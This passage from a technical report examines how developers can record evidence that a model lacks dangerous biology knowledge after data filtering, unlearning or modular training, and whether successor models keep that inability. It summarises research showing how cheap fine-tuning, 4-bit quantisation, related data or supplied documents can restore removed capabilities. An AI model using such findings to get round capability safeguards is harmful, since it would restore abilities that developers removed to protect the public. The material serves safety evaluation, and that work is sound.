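Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved weights. The model is also trained on some of the harmless text with those weights switched off, so that it can work without them later. To measure how much knowledge leaks into the other weights, the team trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved weights. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. A developer using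 this method can therefore record an estimate of how much the model learned from labelling errors, as well as the number of errors.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each sensitive subject its own removable module, so that one training run produces versions with different sets of abilities. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they labelled only half the training data, the model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. For a model trained on data filtered with the same labels, the figure was 85%. Some of that 60% reflects general command of language, but the result is far from showing that the model could do nothing useful with the removed subjects. The experiments measured text prediction,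 so the record should not present them as evidence about laboratory work.

For a model with removable modules, the record also needs to specify whether the developer deleted the module or only switched it off. Roland and colleagues could restore an ability to its ordinary level by turning its module back up, so if the module is still in the file, anyone who can edit the model can recover the ability with almost no effort. Roland and colleagues also do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the separation. Almost every commercial model gets this training, so a developer would have to test the finished model before crediting it with the result.

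A developer who used unlearning has the least to write under "mechanism", because the model did learn the material. Shilov and colleagues compared the methods by trying to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. An unlearned version matched an untreated model after 13 million tokens of biology text. Filtered versions needed 85 to 92 million tokens, and a version made with selective gradient masking needed 92 million.

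### Filling in the record for *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* comes from researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It contains nearly everything a baseline for successor models needs, though they did not write it for that purpose. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the same sources without filtering.

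The team tested a narrower ability than the title suggests. They measured "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning specialist facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, using a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. A low score is evidence that the model does not know those facts, but only indirect evidence that it could not help someone make a weapon, which also takes practical skill and planning.

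The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the sensitive topics. Any document containing two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that was richer in scientific text. The "weak" filter uses the classifier in the final phase only, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

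On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The team had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. The test set is weighted heavily toward scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the filter may do worse on other kinds of text. The web text in the main phase was in English, so a successor trained in several languages would need its own estimate of how much the filter catches.

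The team found that the standard test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also used a second format that shows the model each answer separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

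On the 868 questions, the strong-filter model scored 35.4% and the unfiltered model 43.0%. In the second format, they scored 24.4% and 36.3%. Their general performance was nearly the same, averaging 55.5% and 56.1% over four standard tests.

The filtered model scored at the level of guessing only in the second format. On ordinary multiple choice it scored ten points above guessing, perhaps because it had learned to spot likely answers. The team also checked whether filtered models did badly only because they had seen too few questions of this type. Extra practice on questions from other subjects raised the scores of the weak-filter model and the unfiltered model by about two points each, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

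A bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model was not very good at the subject either. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight Meta model of similar size, scored 64.6% on the 868 questions. The record therefore shows that filtering prevented a modest ability from developing.

To test recovery, the team fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers behind the questions. Two passes through the papers took about 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps, compared with 3,000 steps in the longest comparable attack they found in earlier work. They ran the attack four times, changing all the weights in two runs and training a small set of added weights in the other two. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected by unlearning methods. The same amount of training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

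The filtered models did well, however, when the testers supplied the missing information, because filtering had left their ability to read and reason intact. The testers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, stopped the models from using the summary. But no version withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

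A developer relying on this record would therefore have to write "no search and no supplied documents" under tools and access. A product that adds a search tool falls outside the claim even if its weights are identical to the reference version's. *Deep Ignorance* argues in partial defence that a person with the search tool could find the papers without the model. This argument is weaker for someone who could find the papers but not understand them.

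### "Cannot" within a budget

In all these experiments, "cannot" is short for a longer statement. Let *s*(*M*, *a*) be the score of model *M* after an attack *a*, and let *A*(*B*, *T*) be the set of all attacks that cost no more than a budget *B* and use only the tools *T*. The claim is that

*s*(*M*, *a*) ≤ *τ* for every *a* in *A*(*B*, *T*),

where *τ* is the highest score at which the testers still treat the ability as absent. A larger budget or an extra tool takes an attacker outside the claim, although the model itself has not changed.

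The claim can also be wrong about attacks within its limits, because testers try only a few of the possible ones. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. A cleverer attack with the same budget might succeed where these failed.

Saying that a model "resists fine-tuning" means little without the attacker's token budget, because budgets vary widely. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens. They describe this attacker as limited and expect that substantially more tokens would partly restore the missing capability. The attacker in *Deep Ignorance* had about 600 times as many tokens.

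Even that larger budget costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. From the reported computing time of roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips for all four attacks, they estimate that one run changing all the weights would take close to 10 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that is about $50.

A rough calculation agrees with them. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack needs

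6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at a third of that speed, would finish in a little over ten hours.

The two papers describe the end of this attack differently. *Deep Ignorance* presents 10,000 steps as the extent of the resistance it demonstrated, while Maiwald and colleagues treat the same figure as an upper limit on the steps needed to recover the lost performance. In their experiments on protein models, they count an ability as recovered when the filtered model matches an unfiltered model of the same size. A baseline record needs a definition of recovery like this one, along with the score at the end of the attack, so that a later reader can tell whether the testers fully recovered the ability or stopped before then.

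The estimate of under $100 also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. *Deep Ignorance* argues that data may be the main obstacle. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for very little money, but collecting good material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The paper bases this on the WMDP project, whose datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and adds that genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. For protein models, by contrast, most of the relevant sequences are public, so computing accounts for most of the cost.

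The record should therefore list separately the computing, data and skill needed to recover the ability, because how hard each is to obtain depends on who is trying. If the notebooks and articles of the vaccine company in the opening example contain what the filter removed, the company already has what is hardest to obtain, and it may restore the ability without meaning to.

### Evidence about the recipe and evidence about the weights

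Some entries in the record describe the recipe, which is the data, filter, architecture and training procedure the developer used to make the model. These entries apply to any model made the same way. Other entries are measurements of one set of weights. The table sorts the entries for the strong-filter model into these two groups.

| Entry | Strong-filter model in *Deep Ignorance* | What it describes |
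|---|---|---|
| Ability denied | Answering WMDP-Bio questions from memory | These weights |
| Mechanism | No training on documents that the blocklist flags | Recipe |
| Training data | 500 billion tokens of English web text, then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions | Recipe |
| Filter | Blocklist of 6,178 terms; two or more exclude a document; 8.42% and 9.36% of documents removed | Recipe |
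| Filter accuracy | Caught 98% of relevant documents; 44% of flagged documents were relevant | Recipe |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | Recipe |
| Test scores | 35.4% and 24.4% (unfiltered model: 43.0% and 36.3%; guessing: 25%) | These weights |
| General performance | 55.5% (unfiltered model: 56.1%) | These weights |
| Recovery cost | Resistance shown up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens; roughly $50 of computing per attack, plus data and skill | These weights |
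| Tools and access | No search or supplied documents; the model does well with the right passage in the prompt | These weights |
| Claim lapses if | Someone trains the model on relevant biology, gives it relevant documents or spends more on an attack | Follows from the entries above |

A developer can compare a proposed change with the recipe entries before running any tests, for instance by checking whether new training data passed through the same blocklist.

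*Deep Ignorance* reports results for four models trained with different combinations of the blocklist and the classifier. They scored 34.0% to 36.8% on multiple choice and 24.4% to 26.8% in the second format, all well below the unfiltered model. Because four separately trained models scored so similarly, the low scores are probably due to filtering and not to an accident of one training run. All four models had 6.9 billion parameters, so the comparison supports the recipe only at that size.

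Results from a single training run are harder to interpret than results from repeated runs. Roland and colleagues trained each of their smaller models three times, but trained only one model at each size from 2 billion parameters upwards. At 5 billion, their method did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to the training settings and expect it to disappear with better ones, but they have no second run at that size to confirm it. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each of their protein models only once, and say that this lowers their confidence in comparisons between sizes.

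The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* took place under a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models are small by commercial standards. Mainly because of cost, a developer of a much larger model will seldom train it twice just to see whether the inability reappears. The developer should therefore record the number of training runs beside each score, so that nobody later mistakes a measurement of one model for a property of the training recipe.

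## Successors made by training the same weights further

Most successors start from the reference version's weights. Someone fine-tunes them, trains them with reinforcement learning, continues pretraining on new text, merges them with another model's weights, or compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. The record's description of the recipe stays true, because none of this alters the original training data or the filter. But the test scores and the recovery cost were measured before the weights changed.

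How much credit carries over depends mainly on how the developer produced the inability. If the developer filtered a subject out of the training data, the successor has to learn that subject before it can use it, whereas after unlearning the knowledge may still be in the weights, and further training may only need to expose it.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised an experiment to distinguish recovering knowledge from learning it afresh. They took a model that unlearning had stopped from giving the years of twentieth-century events, split the events at random into five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Testing it on the same events used for retraining would show little, because the model might have learned those years afresh. They chose independent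 facts, so that learning one year would not help the model guess another. If accuracy on the fifth group rises, the answers must already have been in the weights.

They tried three unlearning methods on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using event years, general exam questions and questions from WMDP. Their measure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining).

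For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, which keeps the rate above zero even when nothing is recovered. A control experiment still supports the main conclusion. Deeb and Roger trained a model on part of a list of invented people's birth years that it had never seen. Its best score on the rest of the list was 31.2%, so the retraining taught it very little about the facts they held back.

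However, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35% when the model had first learned the invented birth years through fine-tuning. Knowledge that a model picks up late seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, so experiments on newly taught facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

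Unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it, because developers change the weights as little as they can to keep the rest of the model working. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, point out that in three popular benchmarks the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is at most a thirtieth of the peak rate in Llama 3 8B's original training. Such small adjustments can stop a model from giving an answer while leaving most of the stored information in place.

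Two papers suggest how much more training it would take to remove the information. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text worse. In a simplified mathematical setting, the method eventually gives a model the same balance of internal features as one retrained without that text, but only after nearly as much training as the retraining took. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on a version with some rules deleted. For a while, they could relearn many of the deleted rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but they lost this advantage after long enough fine-tuning. Unlearning can therefore remove knowledge in principle, but a developer who stops as soon as the test scores fall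 has probably stopped too early.

Confining knowledge to reserved weights and then deleting them works more like filtering. The model that Shilov and colleagues made this way was slow to relearn biology, but it also had slightly less general knowledge than their filtered models, which might have explained the slowness. So they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, and it was still about as slow to relearn biology as those models were.

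### What the new training data contains

New training data can contain the removed subject itself, harmless material related to it, or material that has nothing to do with it.

Fine-tuning on the removed subject restores an unlearned ability almost immediately. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the best version from each method answered 24% to 32%. When the team fine-tuned these models for at most 16 steps, scores rose by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model working well. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. Those 64 examples contain far too little text to teach a model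 the subject, so the models must have retained most of the knowledge.

Filtered models recover more slowly because they have to learn the material, but the size of the difference varies between experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did not recover for thousands of training steps. Rathi and Radford found a much smaller gap at 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing unlearning took two-thirds as many tokens as undoing a document filter, and a thirteenth as many as undoing the removal of individual tokens. The unlearned model's prediction error also dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

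Glarou and Jaggi report that a filtered model recovered with far less training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model after removing the most medical fifth of its text. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of PubMed papers, the length of a short book, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding unlearning after the filter raised the amount needed to only 150,000 tokens, while training against medical text at intervals throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million. Some of the quick recovery may reflect writing style rather than medical knowledge, because only the filtered model got practice in PubMed's style. Even so, a developer cannot assume that its filter will withstand millions of tokens of further training just because the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did, and has to measure how much training its own model needs to recover.

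A customer's data will more often be harmless in itself but related to the removed subject. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that such data can revive unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence naming Hermione Granger removed. The model began to name her in its answers again, although this became harder the longer the unlearning had gone on. In another experiment, they retrained on general paragraphs based on public articles, and the model again gave relevant answers about hazardous biology, even though none of the paragraphs answered the test questions.

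*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that text related to a removed topic had little of its previously reported advantage in restoring that topic once every dataset was given the same number of training steps and the best score was counted. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, had found stronger recovery when the new text was closer to the removed topic, which supported the view that related text brings back the topic because of its content. The 2026 paper identified two faults in that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others, and the benchmark recorded scores after one pass through the data, although recovery can peak at other times.

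They argue that whether further training revives unlearned knowledge depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their topic. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, then tried to recover those ten authors' full names. In one comparison, training on other questions about the same authors recovered nothing, but training on questions that asked for different authors' full names, worded in the same way, soon recovered the missing names. The model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, so the effect of sentence form may differ for knowledge from pretraining. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why harmless text revives unlearned knowledge, but it is also limited to knowledge learned through fine-tuning.

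These results undermine the most natural check on a customer's data, which is to search it for virology. Even if a developer finds none, training an unlearned model on the data may not be safe.

The best evidence on how fine-tuning on related data affects filtered models comes from Maiwald and colleagues. They took a 3-billion-parameter protein model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The rank correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and measured results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral measurements, chosen to be unlike the fine-tuning data, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap.

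Some of this gain has little to do with viruses, because the fine-tuning taught the model the task of predicting the effects of mutations. The unfiltered model also improved at this task and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filtered model was still missing something. But a safety argument usually depends on what a model can do, rather than how far it trails another model, and fine-tuning on permitted data had made this model more capable.

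In *Deep Ignorance*, the team had another model rewrite the removed papers with false content, hoping that training on errors would make the truth harder to learn. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the hazardous biology questions instead. The team suspects that the documents made the models better at spotting likely answers without teaching them the facts, but correct details that survived the rewriting could also explain the increase. A higher score after harmless training is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the ability has returned.

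Filtered and unlearned models differ most clearly when they are trained further on unrelated data. In *Deep Ignorance*, long training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models unchanged but quickly undid unlearning by circuit breaking. Unlearning does not always fail so completely. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still scored well below the original model in hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Abilities that nobody meant to remove can return in a similar way. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models that learned mathematics from repeated solutions, lost some of it when they were fine-tuned further, and regained it after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources.

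A filtered model should therefore keep its inability credit after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material, while an unlearned model needs new tests even after that kind of fine-tuning. But the direct evidence for filtered language models is narrow, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had no dedicated training in following instructions.

Continued pretraining usually mixes all three kinds of data in quantities too large for anyone to read. The developer can estimate how much of the removed subject gets through. If there are *N* new tokens, a share *q* of them concerns the removed subject and the filter misses a share *m* of that, then

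leaked tokens = *N* × *q* × *m*.

If a developer trains on 50 billion new tokens, 1% of them concern the subject, and the filter misses 2% of those, 10 million tokens leak. That is a hundred times what Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo their filter, but a thirtieth of what the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. A model probably learns less from leaked text scattered through billions of other tokens than from the same text concentrated by an attacker. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* must also have missed some relevant documents during pretraining, and the models still scored low. But nobody has measured how much difference the scattering makes, so a developer should not rely on it.

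### Compression and merging

Compression can restore unlearned knowledge without further training. Quantisation, the usual method, rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The allowed values are then 25 apart in a 4-bit format and about 1.6 apart in an 8-bit format. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 8, the 4-bit format rounds both numbers to zero, which erases the change, while the 8-bit format rounds them to different values.

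"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" reports tests of six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. With one method, a score for reproducing the text of the books rose from 13.0 to 75.6.

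The team also compressed models that had been fine-tuned without the unwanted text. In 4-bit form, these models' scores for knowledge of that text rose from 33.1 to 36.0 for the news articles and fell from 28.9 to 24.1 for the books. This is the closest evidence on how a filtered model would behave, and it is reassuring because there was no hidden knowledge for compression to uncover. However, the team left the text out of fine-tuning, whereas a developer's filter leaves it out of pretraining. Testing a compressed version of a filtered model directly would take little effort.

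By 2026, this weakness of unlearning looked fixable. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation, that rounding erases changes smaller than about half a step, so larger changes should survive. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method whose effect largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful in general. A developer that unlearns this way has a better case for carrying credit over to a compressed copy. The result does not extend to a copy that someone trains further, because training can undo changes that survive rounding.

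Merging combines the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them. Researchers have even used it for unlearning: *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a system that merges two complementary models to balance forgetting against the knowledge worth keeping. There seems to be no published test of whether merging restores an ability that a developer has removed. For unlearned models, the arithmetic is discouraging. If unlearning changed the original weights from *w* to *w* + *δ*, averaging the result with the original gives

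½ (*w* + *δ*) + ½ *w* = *w* + ½ *δ*,

which halves a change that was small to begin with. For a filtered model, the danger is that the other model learned the subject from its own data. Until someone tests this, a merged model should get credit only if the developer has a record for both models and tests the result.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most important change that researchers have not tested on filtered models. It may restore little of what filtering removed, because it supplies few new documents and because *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* cites earlier studies in which it mostly reweighted reasoning that the base model could already produce. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions.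 Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's original internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

Both findings are reassuring about filtered models, because a method that mostly reuses what is already in the weights cannot easily add facts that the weights lack. They are less reassuring about unlearned models, whose weights still contain the hidden knowledge. Rewarding success in a neighbouring subject might bring that knowledge out.

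Reinforcement learning can also add unscreened text to the training data. If a model searches the web while it practises, its successful attempts may quote pages that the developer's filter never screened, and the developer then trains the model on those attempts.

The closest thing to a test comes from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. They trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing. The resulting model performed worse than OpenAI o3, which was below the level that OpenAI calls High for biological risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded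 that the larger model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

This approach is useful for inability credit because OpenAI built and tested the most dangerous successor to gpt-oss it could, instead of waiting to see what customers would do, and that gives some assurance about milder successors. But Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models, not with a copy of itself trained on different data, so their result cannot show whether a filter withstands reinforcement learning. Testing that would take a long reinforcement learning run on a filtered model and on an unfiltered model made in the same way, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

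### Whether better reasoning can replace missing knowledge

A successor may become much better at reasoning without seeing any new dangerous material. Whether it could then work out what the filter removed depends on the kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which nobody can settle just by thinking about it. Much of experimental biology is similar, since people often learn the effect of a particular mutation by measuring it. But a capable person can often work out a project plan, or a way around a laboratory problem, from general principles.

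Maiwald and colleagues provide the best evidence that models do not readily fill such gaps. When they left some groups of viruses out of the training data, performance fell mainly on those groups, and training on the remaining viruses did little to make up for it. Their result fits the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which models can pick up without exact information.

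Some evidence points the other way. In the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, fine-tuning on non-viral proteins closed at least a third of the gap. Claude Opus 5 became better at finding software flaws than its predecessor, although Anthropic gave neither model training aimed at cybersecurity. Reasoning did not clearly replace missing documents in either case, because the protein model got new data on the relevant task and Anthropic withheld practice in the skill rather than documents.

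On this evidence, better reasoning is unlikely to restore isolated facts and fairly likely to restore skills that draw on general knowledge. However, the filtering experiments used small models, and protein models do not reason in words, so these results are weak evidence about a strong system that can work on a problem for hours.

Someone planning to cause harm would need both facts and skills. If a successor has regained the skills, it can get the facts from a search tool or from documents its user supplies, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could. A developer whose successor reasons much better than the reference version should therefore claim credit only for the missing facts, and only for uses where the successor has neither source.

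### Checks before the credit carries over

The easiest way to check a successor of a filtered model is to search everything used in the new training, including ordinary documents, reinforcement learning tasks and the pages that search tools return. For a merged model, this includes the other model's training data. The developer should run the version of the filter named in the record, so that the new material meets the same standard as the old. Searching only for a few obvious words can miss relevant documents that use other terms, a mistake made by the San Onofre inspector who relied on a word search.

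If the search finds material on the removed subject, the developer can compare the amount with the recovery cost. Let *R* be the smallest number of tokens that restored the ability in tests on the reference version. Let *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on be the numbers of tokens on the removed subject in each training run since then, counting repeated passes. The credit can carry over only if

*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ ≤ *f* × *R*,

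where *f* is a safety margin well below 1. The margin allows for cheaper ways of restoring the ability that the testers did not try. Nuclear operators may use up a tenth of the remaining gap to a dose limit without approval, and a tenth might serve here too, though no experiment supports that figure. The nuclear allowance starts afresh after each change. This sum always starts from the reference version, so ten small fine-tuning runs count as much as one large one.

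Suppose the vaccine company in the opening example trains on 3,000 virology articles. The papers in *Deep Ignorance* averaged about 6,200 tokens, so one pass through the articles would take about 19 million tokens. If the developer treats the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* as *R* and sets *f* to a tenth, the limit is 30.5 million, which allows one pass but not two. If the model instead recovers after 100,000 tokens, as the one Glarou and Jaggi trained did, a single pass is nearly 190 times the amount needed for recovery, so even one is unacceptable. The decision for the same customer and articles can therefore depend on how well the original inability held up.

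Counting tokens does not catch the effects of related data or better reasoning, so the developer also needs a short probe of the finished successor. Asking questions alone is not enough, but the probe can include a little fine-tuning on the removed subject, followed by questions that the fine-tuning data does not answer. Che and colleagues found that the better of two brief fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompting attacks on 64 of their 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

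The developer should run the same probe on the reference version. If the successor does clearly better, the change has probably restored some of the ability, and the successor needs a full retest. If both models score poorly, the result is weaker evidence of inability when the inability came from unlearning, because some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning down. Deeb and Roger exposed the knowledge behind one such method only after a wide search through training settings. If both models answer the held-back questions well, the reference version already had the knowledge and should not have received the credit.

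## Successors trained from scratch with the same data filter

A successor trained from new random weights inherits the reference version's training recipe but none of its hidden knowledge. The record's entries on the recipe still apply if the developer followed it again, but the test scores and recovery effort recorded for the reference version do not.

A successor trained from scratch is usually larger than its predecessor, trained on newer text, or built with a different architecture. Each of these changes could make the data filter work better or worse, but so far there is good evidence only about size.

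### Protein models of five sizes

Maiwald and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on model size, using protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models process a protein as a string of amino acids and learn by predicting the ones the researchers have masked. The team trained each size on about 315 billion tokens from a public database of roughly 50 million protein sequences, then repeated the training with up to four filters, which they call tiers.

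| Tier | What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Filtering did more damage to larger models. The next table compares models trained with the tier 1 filter to models of the same size trained without filtering. The first measure is the error in guessing masked amino acids, in nats (a unit of prediction error). The second is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations.

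| Parameters | Added error on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The performance loss on mutations is statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. In a third test, the models had to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering reduced precision on viral proteins by 1.58 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.80 points at 3 billion. On non-viral proteins, the prediction error changed by at most 0.008 nats at any size.

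The damage was very uneven across viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the added error in the 3-billion-parameter model. On nine sets of mutation measurements from the influenza family, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018, so a developer could not credit this filter with an inability to predict influenza mutations. If the filtered model predicts them poorly, the unfiltered model does about equally poorly, and the inability is known from testing.

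### Language models show the same trend

Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text also had more effect on larger language models. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size whether they filtered whole documents or single tokens. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp but kept virology, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their larger filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on the rest.

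Roland and colleagues suggest a reason. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from permitted text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement on a subject comes from text about that subject. This is speculation, but it would also explain the protein results.

Because the results for proteins and text agree, it is reasonable to expect that a filter that made a difference in the reference version will also do so in a somewhat larger successor. The evidence covers only models of up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses.

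### A wider gap can hide a more capable model

These comparisons measure how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size. Inability credit depends on what the filtered model can do. Let *u*(*N*) be an unfiltered model's score on the dangerous subject at *N* parameters, and *f*(*N*) a filtered model's score. The gap is *u*(*N*) − *f*(*N*), but the credit requires

*f*(*N*) ≤ *τ*,

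where *τ* is again the highest score at which testers still treat the ability as absent. If both scores rise with size and *u* rises faster, the gap widens while *f* gets closer to *τ*.

As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the tier 1 filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered model therefore gained about 36% as much from scale as the unfiltered one, though with so few viral measurements the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations it gained 99% as much. If the testers had set *τ* at 0.05 above the smallest model's score, the smallest filtered model would have passed and the largest would have failed, even though filtering had almost no effect on the smallest and a large effect on the largest.

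Part of this gain seems to come from permitted data that resembles the removed data. At 8 and 35 million parameters, removing similar proteins from other organisms in addition to the viral ones made no detectable difference. At 3 billion, it added 0.086 nats of error on viral proteins, about a third of the total effect of the tier 0 filter. The larger model had evidently learned something about viruses from those similar proteins. A developer who chose a filter by testing it on small models would have seen no reason to remove these proteins, and would have used too narrow a filter on the large model.

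The language results allow a rough estimate of absolute ability. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size, so training computation grew with the square of the number of parameters. If a filtered model does as well on the removed subject as an unfiltered one trained with 1/*s* of the computation, the unfiltered model of equal ability has about

*N* / √*s*

parameters. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with document filtering, *s* was about 30, which gives an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. With token filtering, *s* was about 7,000, which gives about 22 million.

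If the reference version had 100 million parameters and a document filter, a successor with 1.8 billion parameters and the same filter would predict medical text better than the reference version would have even without the filter. The old evidence of inability would then no longer apply to the successor, even though the filter worked better on the larger model. With token filtering, a successor can grow much more before this happens, but larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones. These figures measure text prediction, and nobody has worked out what they mean for practical help with a dangerous task.

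A small reference version may also fail a test because of its size rather than the filter. Rathi and Radford gave medical exam questions only to their largest models, because the smaller ones did too badly even without filtering. An inability caused by size would go away in a larger successor whatever the filter did, so the developer needs to show that an otherwise identical unfiltered model passes the same test.

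### What it costs to restore the ability

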